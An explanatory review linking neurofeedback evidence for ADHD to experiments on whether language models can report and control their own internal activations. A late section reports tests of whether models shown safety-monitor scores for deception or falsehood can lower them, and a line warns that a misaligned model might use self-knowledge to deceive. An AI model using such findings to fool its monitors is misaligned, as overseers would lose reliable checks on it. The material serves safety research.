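*Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* (Westwood, Aggensteiner and colleagues, *JAMA Psychiatry*, 2024) combined 38 randomised trials with 2,472 participants. It separated two kinds of symptom rating. One came from the person closest to the treatment, such as a parent when the child trained at home. This person nearly always knew that the child was being treated. The other came from someone who probably didn't know, such as a teacher when the child trained in a clinic, or a parent in a trial with sham feedback.

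The table compares their results with two earlier analyses by the same group of European ADHD researchers. Each number is a standardised mean difference, which is the extra improvement in the neurofeedback group divided by the spread of symptom scores among patients. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The 2013 figures are for total symptoms, and the later ranges also include separate results for inattention and hyperactivity.

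| Year of analysis | Raters closest to the treatment | Probably blinded raters |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 2016 | 0.26 to 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.17 |
| 2024 | 0.19 to 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.04 |

The 2024 blinded estimate for total symptoms was 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.18), which makes a worthwhile average benefit unlikely. The estimate was 0.05 in the 14 trials whose control groups had sham feedback or a similar activity, such as feedback on muscle tension.

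Parents and teachers also see children in different places, so neurofeedback might improve behaviour at home without teachers seeing it. Westwood and colleagues had too few suitable trials to test this. The result from the sham-controlled trials makes it less likely, because parents in those trials could be blinded too.

Expectation also seems to affect how patients rate themselves. *A pilot meta-analysis on self-reported efficacy of neurofeedback for adolescents and adults* (Fan et al., 2022) combined five trials in which patients rated their own symptoms. Neurofeedback had no advantage overall. But when the comparison was limited to people on a waiting list or in their usual care, patients who received neurofeedback reported a clear improvement in attention, with an effect of about 0.48. A placebo effect would produce this pattern, because people on a waiting list know they have had no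 new treatment.

### The dispute over placebo effects

Robert Thibault and Amir Raz have argued that placebo effects and other influences unrelated to the brain signal explain most of the clinical benefit of EEG neurofeedback. On this view, patients can really improve, but they would improve about as much with a convincing sham treatment.

Researchers who favour neurofeedback reply that the averages mix good methods with bad ones. *Neurofeedback and Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity-Disorder (ADHD) in Children* (Martijn Arns and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on a few well-established protocols. It cites effects of 0.45 in parents' ratings and 0.36 in teachers' ratings from the 2016 analysis, along with four larger trials that all found a benefit. *Clinical and Experimental Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Neurofeedback in ADHD* (Bussalb, Congedo and colleagues, 2019) says that each meta-analysis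 of the previous decade contradicted the last, partly because the trials used different techniques.

The newer data support this reply only in part. Among trials of the established protocols, Westwood and colleagues found a blinded effect of 0.21 (interval 0.02 to 0.40). This is statistically significant but probably too small to matter much to patients. It is also lower than the 0.36 from 2016, which came from only three trials. Both sides have commercial ties. Some of Bussalb's team worked for the company Mensia Technologies, and several members of the European group disclose links to makers of ADHD drugs.

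A more serious gap is that only about half of the trials with blinded ratings checked whether patients had learned to control the signal. If patients hadn't learned, the trial provides little evidence about whether control would have helped. The five trials that demonstrated learning had a combined effect of 0.23, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.49, which is compatible with no benefit or a medium one. The ADHD trials are therefore good evidence that neurofeedback as clinics have offered it does little on average, but much weaker evidence that changing the brain signal does nothing.

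The signal may be a poor choice of training target. The review *Transdiagnostic EEG Signatures in ASD and ADHD* reports that an unusually high ratio of theta to beta activity at the start does not reliably predict which patients benefit. If the ratio isn't part of what causes the symptoms, patients could learn to control it perfectly without their symptoms improving.

Better reporting would make these explanations easier to tell apart. In 2020 Tomas Ros and many other neurofeedback researchers published a consensus checklist called CRED-nf. They recommended that researchers preregister their studies, include a control group or condition, and blind participants and raters where possible. They also recommended reporting how the signal was computed, what strategies participants used, whether participants learned to control the signal, and whether those who controlled it better also improved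 more. A correlation between control and improvement can't prove that one caused the other, since motivated patients may do better at both. But if there is no correlation in a large trial, the signal is unlikely to be responsible for the benefit.

### Lessons for systems other than people

Huang's objection about voxels applies to any system with a readout, because many internal states can produce the same score. The probe in the earlier worked example would give the activation vectors (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and (0, 0, 2.7) the same score of 0.82. A better score therefore doesn't establish that the system has reached the intended state. Somebody has to measure the target property separately, for example by checking whether a model's answers are true.

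The control conditions can also be used with AI models. A system's scores can drift during a long session whatever feedback it gets, which is why Aoki and colleagues gave language models random scores in some sessions. The fear experiments suggest a second control, which is to give feedback on one property and also measure a similar one that gets no feedback. If both change equally, the feedback probably had a general effect.

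Blinded rating also remains necessary, because a rater who knows which of a model's answers followed feedback may grade those more generously, as a hopeful parent might.

Other placebo explanations depend on being human. We have no good reason to think that a language model is encouraged by a kind therapist or hopes to get well. A model with fixed weights also starts each new conversation in the same condition, so it can't recover with time. But regression to the mean can still occur. If a tester picks a model's worst answers and asks for new ones, the new answers will tend to be better even if the feedback is useless. The words that come with a score, such as an instruction to be more careful or a remark that something is checking the model's answers, could also change what it writes, even if the score were meaningless.

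## Can a language model learn to state its own readouts?

Language models can predict some of their own readouts after seeing a few dozen labelled examples, and with training they can describe their activations in words. Success at these tasks is hard to interpret because the text a model is processing often contains enough information to answer correctly. More informative experiments change a model's activations while keeping the text the same, or compare the model with others that learned from the same data. These experiments show that a model's reports depend on its activations, and that a model sometimes describes itself better than other models can. They have not yet identified a separate process by which a model monitors its activations.

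### Labelling sentences by their activations

Ji-An and colleagues designed a reporting task that starts with first-person sentences about moral and immoral behaviour. They ran each sentence through a model, averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens, and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction. They labelled sentences above the median 1 and the others 0.

The model then received a series of labelled sentences, followed by a new sentence to label. It was told that the label was a score for "the activation of your brain when speaking each sentence", but not which direction the label came from. For example, a sentence about helping a stranger might have the label 1 and one about cheating in an exam the label 0. The model has to work out what separates them and use that to label a sentence about stealing food. The researchers took whichever of "0" and "1" the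 model gave the higher probability as its answer.

One of the directions came from a probe for morality. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much activations vary along them across sentences. The first accounts for the most variation and the 512th for very little. Most of the components have no clear meaning.

Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate when it had more examples. Its accuracy on the morality direction rose quickly, then levelled off above its accuracy on any of the principal components. It did better on components that accounted for more variation. Accuracy also differed between layers, and neither a direction's meaning nor the amount of variation it accounted for explained those differences.

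To find out how accurate a report could be, the researchers fitted a logistic regression classifier on all the activations. This "ideal observer" did far better than the model. The activations therefore contained the information needed to get the labels right, but much of it did not reach the model's answers.

### Working out the label from the text

A person could do fairly well at the same task just by reading, so success doesn't require privileged access. Aoki and colleagues make this objection and illustrate it with a dispute about sampling temperature.

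Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. Higher temperatures make its text more varied and sometimes strange. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) tested whether Google's Gemini could report its own temperature. When asked directly, Gemini usually failed to recognise that it had such a setting, and some answers confused it with body temperature. It seemed to do better when it first wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged the temperature from that sentence. The paper counts this as a lightweight form of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report.

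In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) compare this with a person who wakes up, looks at a thermometer and reports a fever. The report is correct, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. They asked four GPT and Gemini models for sentences that were factual, crazy or neither, at sampling temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature of sentences generated at clearly low or clearly high settings. They did no better on their own sentences than on those of other models, and no better than guessing on either.

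*Can LLMs Introspect?* tests Ji-An's task for the same weakness. In one test, the researchers shuffled the morality labels before fitting the probe, which still produced a direction in the model's activations, but one unrelated to morality. The model's accuracy on this direction fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. In another test, simple classifiers predicted the labels for the principal components using only the token vectors from before the first layer, where the model has not yet combined information across words. With the same number of examples, the classifiers matched or beat the model.

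These tests don't prove that the model had no access to its activations. It might have access to a few meaningful directions but not to arbitrary ones, which is close to what Ji-An and colleagues conclude. But their task can't distinguish such access from reading comprehension. *Can LLMs Introspect?* adds that relying on activations would not be enough to show introspection. Every answer a model gives depends on its activations, and nobody thinks a model is introspecting when it classifies a film review as positive.

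### Changing the activations and keeping the text

If a model's report changes while the text stays the same, the text can't have caused the change. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning in an experiment on conflicting answers.

The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B and Google's Gemma-3-27B questions containing a false claim, for example that the capital of France is New York. While a model reasons about such a question, its activations can represent both Paris and New York. To measure how strongly they represent each, the researchers copied activation vectors into a separate run of the same model, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, the vector counted towards Paris. The score for each answer is the average of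 these counts over layers and tokens. The researchers call this score the dominance of a belief. By "belief" they mean a representation that guides the answer, whether or not the model treats it as true.

They sorted the scores into low, middle and high, gave the model 30 labelled questions, and asked it to predict the labels of new ones. Its accuracy was between 42% and 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. The objection to Ji-An's result applies here too. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports that classifiers given only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 48% to 57%. But those classifiers had up to 450 examples to learn from, so it isn't clear that a model could learn the same pattern from 30.

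Two further results are harder to explain by the text of the questions. On 356 questions where the two models' scores differed, each model predicted its own labels better than the other model's. The researchers also added an activation vector representing the false answer to the model's activations while it processed the question. This changed the model's reports even though the wording of the question stayed the same.

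| Model's report | Gemma before | Gemma after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer is "high" | 17% | 47% | 7% | 24% |
| False answer is "low" | 54% | 20% | 64% | 40% |
| True answer is "high" | 35% | 23% | 36% | 5% |
| True answer is "low" | 48% | 58% | 23% | 73% |

A vector of the same size for an unrelated name moved the average report by only 0.09 on the three-point scale, while the vector for the false answer moved it by 0.52. The reports therefore depend on what the activations represent, and a general disturbance does not explain the change.

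But the added vector may work much like extra words about New York. It makes New York more prominent as the model processes the question, and that same processing could produce a higher label without anything that monitors the activations. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept this, and add that they chose each vector because their own measure had detected the false answer in it, so the change and the measurement are not independent. The results were weaker on a second task, working out what a pronoun refers to. Llama's accuracy there was barely above chance, and the added vector made little difference to its reports.

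A more direct test is to ask a model whether anyone has altered its activations. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, told two large open models that an experimenter might inject a "thought", and asked them to name it. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent responses but named the right concept in at most 14%. It reported none in 30 trials without an injection. Three-quarters of the wrong concepts it named were "apple". The injections also led it, less often, to report plainly false things, such as feeling that it had hands.

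*Can LLMs Introspect?* adds trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too. In such experiments, models seem to detect that something is unusual but have little information about what it is or where it came from.

### Training a model to explain itself

A prompt with labelled examples may give a model too little practice at a difficult skill. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) changed the models' weights instead. They used existing interpretability tools to produce correct answers to three kinds of question, then trained models to write those answers.

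One kind of question is about what makes a particular sparse autoencoder feature active. The researchers insert the feature's direction into the model's input as if it were a word, and train the model to write the feature's existing label. Another kind is about cause and effect inside the model. While a model processes "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and the explaining model has to predict whether the answer changes and what it becomes. The last kind is about multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as "Hint: A". The explaining model has to predict what would happen to the answer without the hint.

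Another language model rated how closely each feature description matched the existing label, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Its ratings agreed with people's 81% of the time. For the other two tasks, an answer counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the output would change and what it would be. The table shows all the scores out of 100.

| Task | Model explained | Same model, trained | Different model, trained | Same model, untrained |
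|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a feature | Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 70 (Qwen3-8B) | 40 |
| Predict the effect of replacing activations | Qwen3-8B | 64 | 54 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5 |
| Predict the effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83 | 58 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 9 |

Training helped. Before training, Qwen predicted that a hint mattered in only 9% of cases, although the researchers had chosen examples in which it mattered about half the time. A model also needed less data to learn to explain itself than to explain another model. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own.

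A model's advantage in explaining itself is harder to interpret, because it seems to come from similar activations, which closely related models can also have. When describing Llama-3.1-8B's features, the older Llama-3-8B scored 77, as good as Llama-3.1-8B's own score. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, but this rose to 74 after the researchers fitted a conversion between its activations and Llama-3.1-8B's.

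A model's advantage on the hint task may have a simpler explanation. To predict how it would answer a question without the hint, the model can work out the answer as it normally would, whereas a different model has to learn which questions the first one gets wrong. This advantage would be real, but it doesn't require the model to examine its own computation, because running it is enough.

Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so the explanations it learns from describe its behaviour before training. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a model trained this way nevertheless described its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. A second model trained to explain the first did worse than the first did at explaining itself.

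*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage on a related task. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each model could predict the other's behaviour as well as the other model could. It is therefore unclear whether models have a general advantage in explaining themselves, and the answer may depend on the task.

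Fine-tuning can also teach a model to base its self-reports on the text instead of its internal activity. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on correct self-reports led a model to bypass the internal signal it was supposed to report. Interventions during training reduced the problem. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that a system can solve standard benchmarks for describing a model's activations without access to that model's internals. High scores on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge.

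### A small adapter for a frozen model

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, avoid changing the model they want to explain. They keep all its weights fixed and train only an adapter, a small function that converts an activation vector into something the model can process as a word. The simplest useful version is

adapted vector = α × activation vector + b

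where α is a single number and b is a vector that stays the same for every input. For Llama-3.1-8B, that makes 4,097 numbers to learn. The researchers put the adapted vector into a prompt that asks for the meaning of a word, in the place where the word would be. They train the adapter on sparse autoencoder features that already have labels, so that the model answers with the right label.

The researchers tested the descriptions with generation scoring, in which the model writes new texts that fit a description and the researchers count how many activate the feature. On Llama-3.3-70B features held out of training, the adapter's descriptions scored 71%. The existing labels scored 63% with five paraphrases each and 55% without them. The same model without an adapter scored 49%. Every method had six attempts per feature, and only the best one counted.

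The adapter therefore did better than the labels it had learned from. This is possible because errors in individual labels partly cancel out over thousands of examples. For one feature, the existing label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", scored 2%, while the adapter's description, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", scored 100%.

The adapter's advantage over the existing labels depends on the model and the score. On one set of features from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter and the paraphrased labels were almost level, at 62.8% and 62.2%. Generation scoring doesn't penalise a description for being too narrow. A description that mentioned only event listeners could get full marks for a feature that responded to every kind of computer code. Detection scoring tests whether a description can be used to pick out the texts that activate a feature. On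 another set, the original labels did slightly better on this test, by 0.82 to 0.81.

The adapter has only a few thousand parameters, too few to store descriptions for tens of thousands of features, and it applies the same transformation to every direction, so the information about each feature must come from the frozen model. The fixed vector b accounts for about 85% of the improvement in training, and it seems mainly to set the kind of description the model writes. When Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter on labels in capital letters, the descriptions came out in capitals but were still accurate.

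This is good evidence that a model can already put some of its own activation vectors into words. But someone else has to extract the vector and insert it into the input, so the task is closer to interpreting a measurement of its own activity than to reporting that activity directly.

### Uses of accurate self-description

Accurate descriptions of a model's activations could reveal conclusions that the model reaches but doesn't write down. For example, Llama-3.1-8B completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens" without mentioning Plato. Pepper and colleagues collected 500 questions of this kind and had the model describe its activations at every layer and token. With a trained adapter, at least one description named the unstated intermediate answer, such as Plato, for 91% of the questions, compared with 56% without training.

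But the researchers already knew which name to look for. On questions where both methods succeeded, only about 4% of the adapter's descriptions contained the name. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to pick it out from many wrong or irrelevant descriptions.

Li and colleagues expect self-descriptions to help find faults in models and make features cheaper to label. People without specialist tools could also ask a model in plain language what had influenced it. Models' written explanations often leave out what decided the answer, and a model that reliably reported using a hint would correct that weakness. Aoki and colleagues suggest that models able to monitor their internal processes might express more appropriate confidence and correct their own mistakes.

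People could also trust such descriptions too much. Li and colleagues recommend checking them against experiments on the model's internals when the stakes are high. They also warn that a misaligned model might use a better understanding of itself to deceive people.

A model might describe a state perfectly and still be unable to change it, just as a person can notice that their heart is racing but be unable to slow it down. Reporting a state requires the state to influence the model's words, while changing it on request requires an instruction or a score to influence the state.

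None of the experiments on reporting required a model to control its own activations. Pepper's model describes an activation in a separate run, after the computation that produced it has finished, so the description can't affect that computation. In the experiment on conflicting answers, the researchers changed the activations and the model only reported a label. Ji-An and colleagues therefore tested control with separate tasks, in which a model had to move its activations towards a given label.

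## Can a language model change its activations when it is shown a score?

Language models can change their readouts considerably when they choose their own words, largely by finding sentences that score well. When researchers fix the sentence, so that a model can change only how it processes the words, most of the models tested so far show little or no reliable control, and a few show a small amount. No model has learned from being shown scores to lower the score of a safety monitor.

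This answer comes mainly from three studies published between May 2025 and October 2026. The second and third each tried to fix a weakness in the one before. All three used in-context feedback, so the models' weights did not change.

### Imitating a label

Ji-An and colleagues tested control with the same kind of material they used in their reporting task. They showed a model up to 256 sentences, each labelled 0 or 1 according to the model's activations along one direction, and asked it to imitate one of the two labels. In what they call explicit control, the model wrote a new sentence. In implicit control, the researchers inserted a random sentence from the dataset into the conversation as the model's reply.

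The researchers then measured how far the activations during the reply lay along the chosen direction. A model that can control its activations should score higher when imitating label 1 than when imitating label 0. The researchers expressed the gap as Cohen's d, a standardised difference like the one in the ADHD analyses. It is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A model might react to the digit 1 itself, so the researchers swapped the labels in half of the runs to cancel that effect.

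The experiments used seven models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-70B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights.) Explicit control worked, and it was strongest along the direction of the morality probe. Among principal components, it was stronger for those that accounted for more of the variation in activations. It also grew with the number of examples and was generally stronger in larger models and deeper layers. Llama-3.1-70B could sometimes push its activations along the morality direction beyond their usual range.

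Implicit control followed a similar pattern, but the effects were much smaller and were close to zero in early layers. Most of the effect in the explicit task therefore seems to have come from the words the model chose.

Some effect remained even when the researchers supplied the words, because a token's activations depend on more than the token itself. At each layer, attention brings in information from earlier in the conversation, so the same sentence produces somewhat different activations after an instruction to imitate label 1 than after an instruction to imitate label 0. Once the sentence is fixed, a model can change its activations only in this way.

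### How many directions can a model control?

A model told to move its activations along one direction usually moves them along others too. To measure this, Ji-An and colleagues divided the effect on the target component by the average effect on all the components they examined, and called this ratio control precision. If the target moved by a d of 0.9 and the average component by 0.6, control precision would be 1.5. A ratio below 1 means that the model moved the target less than the average component.

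The average ratio was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 to 512. The researchers therefore estimate that the space a model can control has between 32 and 128 dimensions, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's activations. They call this limited set of directions the model's "metacognitive space" and liken it to the monkeys' intrinsic manifold.

The estimate is rough because it rests on seven components, with none tested between the 32nd and the 128th, and on a cutoff of 1 that the researchers chose for convenience. Ji-An and colleagues also found that instructions aimed at a different direction usually moved the later components more than instructions aimed at those components themselves, so the models had not learned what the labels for those components measured.

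### Control or pattern matching?

The objection that the text gives the answer away also applies to explicit control, as Aoki and colleagues point out. If the sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts, the model can write about another kind act, and its activations will lie further along the morality direction because the words are about kindness. The same would happen if the model read those words in somebody else's text.

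Inserting the sentence doesn't fully answer this objection. After seeing the examples, a model may prepare to write something kind, and its activations may still reflect this plan when the researchers insert a sentence about theft. That plan would then raise the probe's score.

A shift in the score is a problem for anyone who relies on a probe to detect unwanted behaviour, whether the shift comes from a leftover plan or from deliberate control. But such a shift is poor evidence that a model can discover what a score measures and then change it, as people and monkeys do in neurofeedback.

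### Fifty scores for the same sentence

To remove the clue, Aoki and colleagues had the model repeat one sentence for 50 turns while it tried to raise an unexplained score from 0 to 100. The scores came from probes for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. An outside observer couldn't tell from the sentence or the numbers which property the model was supposed to change.

The model has more information than the observer does, because attention can draw on the activations of earlier turns as well as the scores that followed them. In principle, a model could find that certain activations came before high scores and then produce more of them. But to learn this, it would need its activations to vary from turn to turn, and when the text is fixed, they vary only because the conversation grows.

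The researchers ran each sentence through three kinds of session. In the first, the score was high when the probe's output was high. In the second, the scale was reversed, so an output of 80 earned a score of 20. In the third, the scores were random. At the middle layer, the sentiment probe's output rose over the 50 turns in all three kinds of session, and the models became more likely to call the sentence positive when asked. Without the sessions that used reversed and random scores, the researchers could have mistaken this rise for successful control.

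The main test was therefore whether the readout ended higher under normal scoring than under reversed scoring. The researchers ran it on four models, three properties and five layers, with two measures (the probe's output and the model's own judgement of the sentence), for a total of 120 tests. After correction for the number of tests, 45 were significant in the right direction. The table shows how many of the ten tests were significant for each combination of model and property.

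| Model | Sentiment | Morality | Truth | Total (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Total (of 40) | 24 | 13 | 8 | 45 |

The correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%, so most of the 45 are probably not due to chance. The feedback affected the activations but didn't reliably push them in the right direction. In at least ten of the 60 tests on the probe's output, normal scoring left the readout lower than reversed scoring did, by a margin that would rarely arise by chance.

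The effects in the right direction were all below 0.5 on Cohen's d for the probe's output and on Cohen's h, a similar measure for proportions, for the models' judgements. Aoki and colleagues call these effects small because 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect. An effect just below 0.5 could still be a sizeable change in the judgements, since a rise from 50% to 74% of sentences called positive would give an h of about 0.5.

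The results may be concentrated in sentiment because a high score reads like praise, which could raise a sentiment probe's reading of the sentence that follows. A sentence that already leans positive earns high scores under normal scoring, which could push its reading up further, and low scores under reversed scoring, which could push it down. The two conditions would then move apart in the right direction even if the model had not learned what the score measured. This would not explain Qwen3-8B's results on morality as easily.

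Telling the models that the score came from their activations didn't seem to make the task easier. When Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment with this explanation, the number of significant tests fell slightly, to 38, most of them again for sentiment and Qwen3-8B.

They don't conclude that control is impossible. Passing their test would show that a model can use information about its activations to change them, but failing shows only that it didn't do so under these conditions. They also don't show that pattern matching caused Ji-An's results. That would require measuring how far a model can move a readout through skill at the task alone, without any access to its activations.

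### Letting another model write

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) measured this by splitting the task between a writer and a subject, which can be the same model or different models. On each turn, the writer produces a sentence. The researchers run it through the subject, compute a score from the subject's activations and show the score to the writer, whose task is to make it as high or as low as possible. The writer might be able to draw on its own activations if it is also the subject, but otherwise it has only the conversation. Any advantage from access to its own activations should therefore appear when the two are the same model.

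The researchers also made the scores hard to guess from the text. Only six of the 42 readouts came from ordinary probes for sentiment, morality or truth. Twelve used directions with no clear meaning, and another 12 used directions that a separate language model could not predict from the words. The last 12 described the path the activations take from one token to the next, such as how sharply it turns.

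They put all 42 on a common scale, on which a typical sentence scores 50 and the middle 98% of sentences span 100 points. Each session lasted 20 turns and had a matching control session with random scores. Each of the five models wrote for itself and for the other four, giving a total of 168,000 sessions.

By the last turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own readouts 24 points in the requested direction compared with the random-score sessions, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. The other three models, GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B, moved theirs by at most one point in either direction. But Gemma and Qwen also moved the other models' readouts by similar amounts, so they seem to have learned from the scores which kinds of sentence did well, even for readouts chosen to be hard to guess.

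A fair comparison has to account for the fact that some models write sentences that shift readouts more, and some have readouts that are easier to shift. Baldelli and colleagues estimated both effects from the 20 pairs in which the writer and subject were different models. Suppose the average shift in those pairs is 6 points, one model's sentences produce shifts 8 points above average, and its own readouts shift 1 point less than average when other models write. The predicted shift when it writes for itself is 6 + 8 − 1 = 13 points. If the observed shift were 20 points, the extra 7 would be evidence that the model was using its own activations.

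None of the five models significantly exceeded its prediction. This is fairly good evidence that writing for oneself gives no large advantage, although only two of the models were skilled enough to test this well.

When Mistral or OLMo wrote, no model's readouts moved, including those of Gemma and Qwen. If Gemma and Qwen could shift their readouts substantially by processing sentences differently, they should have done so no matter which model was writing. Most of their success therefore came from the choice of words, as Aoki and colleagues suspected. Word choice could still have hidden a smaller effect of processing, so the researchers ran a second experiment with fixed sentences.

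### The objective difference

In the second experiment, Baldelli and colleagues inserted the same sentence as the model's reply on each of 30 turns. The model wrote nothing, so two sessions with the same sentence and instructions differed only in the scores it received. The researchers tested ten models on 40 sentences and all 42 readouts.

Random scores are an imperfect control. Real scores tend to be similar from one turn to the next, while random ones jump around, and a model's activations may respond to that difference even if the model isn't trying to change the score. Baldelli and colleagues therefore gave each model both instructions, to raise the score and to lower it, and compared the results. The invented numbers below show why this helps.

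| Model and instruction | Final readout with real scores | Final readout with random scores | Control effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, raise | 58 | 54 | +4 |
| Model A, lower | 57 | 53 | +4 |
| Model B, raise | 55 | 53 | +2 |
| Model B, lower | 50 | 52 | −2 |

The control effect is the readout with real scores minus the readout with random scores. Judged only on its attempts to raise the score, model A looks twice as good as model B. But its readout goes up by the same amount when it is supposed to go down, so real scores raise it whatever the model is asked to do. The objective difference subtracts one control effect from the other:

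objective difference = control effect when raising − control effect when lowering

The difference is 4 − 4 = 0 for model A and 2 − (−2) = 4 for model B. Only model B responds differently to the feedback depending on its goal. Two of the real models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, behaved somewhat like model A.

Three of the ten models had a positive objective difference at the end of the session. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.4. The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero. In the two Qwen models, the effect appeared within a few turns and lasted, and most of it came from readouts taken about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Gemma's effect appeared only in the last few turns, and at the final turn it was visible only in sessions where the researchers had told the model how they computed the score. This information did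 not change the effect in the Qwen models.

These effects are very small. If scores for ordinary sentences follow a bell curve, the standard deviation on this scale is about 21 points, and 1.8 points is less than a tenth of that. The contrast with free writing is even greater than 24 points against 1.8, because the 24 points were Gemma's average movement under one instruction, while the 1.8 points are the whole gap between two opposite instructions.

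But the effects are also hard to dismiss. They are averages over many readouts, most with no obvious meaning, so a link between praise and positive sentiment is unlikely to explain them. Pattern matching in the choice of sentences can't explain them either, because the models didn't choose any sentences. The main remaining doubt, which the researchers raise themselves, is that random scores might affect a model differently when it is trying to raise a score than when it is trying to lower one. The subtraction would not remove that difference.

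The scores enter the model as text and alter how it processes a sentence several tokens later, but the mechanism is unclear. Baldelli and colleagues suggest tracing it by changing activations directly and observing the effects.

The results of the two fixed-sentence studies are reasonably consistent. Qwen3-32B did badly in both. Qwen3-8B, which had the most significant results in Aoki's experiment, was not among Baldelli's ten models, and the three models that showed control in Baldelli's experiment are newer than any Aoki tested. The differences in results could therefore come from the models as much as from the methods.

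### Scores from safety monitors

The readouts in these experiments were mostly of scientific interest. A developer is more likely to worry that a model could learn to evade a monitor if it received the monitor's scores. Ji-An and colleagues raised this possibility and suggested that monitors should use directions that are harder for models to control.

Baldelli and colleagues tested this with monitors for six properties, including falsehood, deception and immoral actions. The monitors varied in quality, with AUROCs that ranged from 0.71 to 0.97 and were lowest for deception. Eight models repeated sentences the monitors flagged and tried to raise or lower the monitor's score over 20 turns.

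On average across the six monitors, no model lowered the score when asked to. Only Qwen3.5-27B had a positive objective difference, about one point, which came from raising the score. Three other models moved slightly in the wrong direction. Telling the models what the monitor detected did not help, and it often had the opposite effect when they were asked to lower the score.

The researchers then let the models write out their reasoning before each repetition. This made the results noisier, and no model had a lasting positive objective difference. Qwen3.5-27B had a few lasting positive results on individual monitors. But each experiment included 96 combinations of model, monitor and amount of information, so a few should stand out by chance.

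This is encouraging for people who use monitors, especially because the models saw their score after every sentence, which would not normally happen when a monitor is in use. However, the experiment tested only cases where the words stay the same. The free-writing experiment showed that a model can change a score much more easily when it can choose its words.

### Control by instruction

Models do much better when told what to represent. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The direction for aquariums was more active than when he told the models not to think about aquariums. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction.

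In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the extra activity had faded by the last layer, so it had essentially no effect on the words the model wrote. Ji-An and colleagues saw a similar drop at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Models may therefore be able to represent something in their middle layers without it reaching their output.

Baldelli and colleagues describe a more demanding case from a 2026 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. When told to silently count the characters in each line of a passage, a model represented the correct number in its activations. To do this, the model has to compute something as well as keep a word active.

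*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports the basic effect in 14 open models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion weights, with no clear trend by size. Because even very small models show it, the post suggests the mechanism may be simple, with attention tagging the concept named in the instruction and no self-monitoring involved. In a separate test, the model could not use this kind of control to evade a deception probe.

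Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) examined this skill in more detail in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*. They gave models 50 neutral sentences to copy and ten concepts, such as bread, to think about. One of their six measures compares telling a model to think about the concept with giving it no instruction. Another compares telling it not to think about the concept with giving it no instruction, and a third tests whether the concept appears in the requested part of the sentence. According to their summary, *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, most of the 25 models could strengthen a concept, adjust its strength and limit it to part of the task, but none could choose the layer at which this happened.

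According to Baldelli and colleagues' summary of the results, telling a model not to think about a concept reduced the concept's presence in its activations only to the level it would have had if nobody had mentioned it. This resembles the monitor experiment, in which the only control that appeared was an increase. It is easier to see how a model could add something to its activations than how it could remove a property that the sentence itself produces. If a model is repeating a false statement, for example, the words keep providing evidence that the statement is false.

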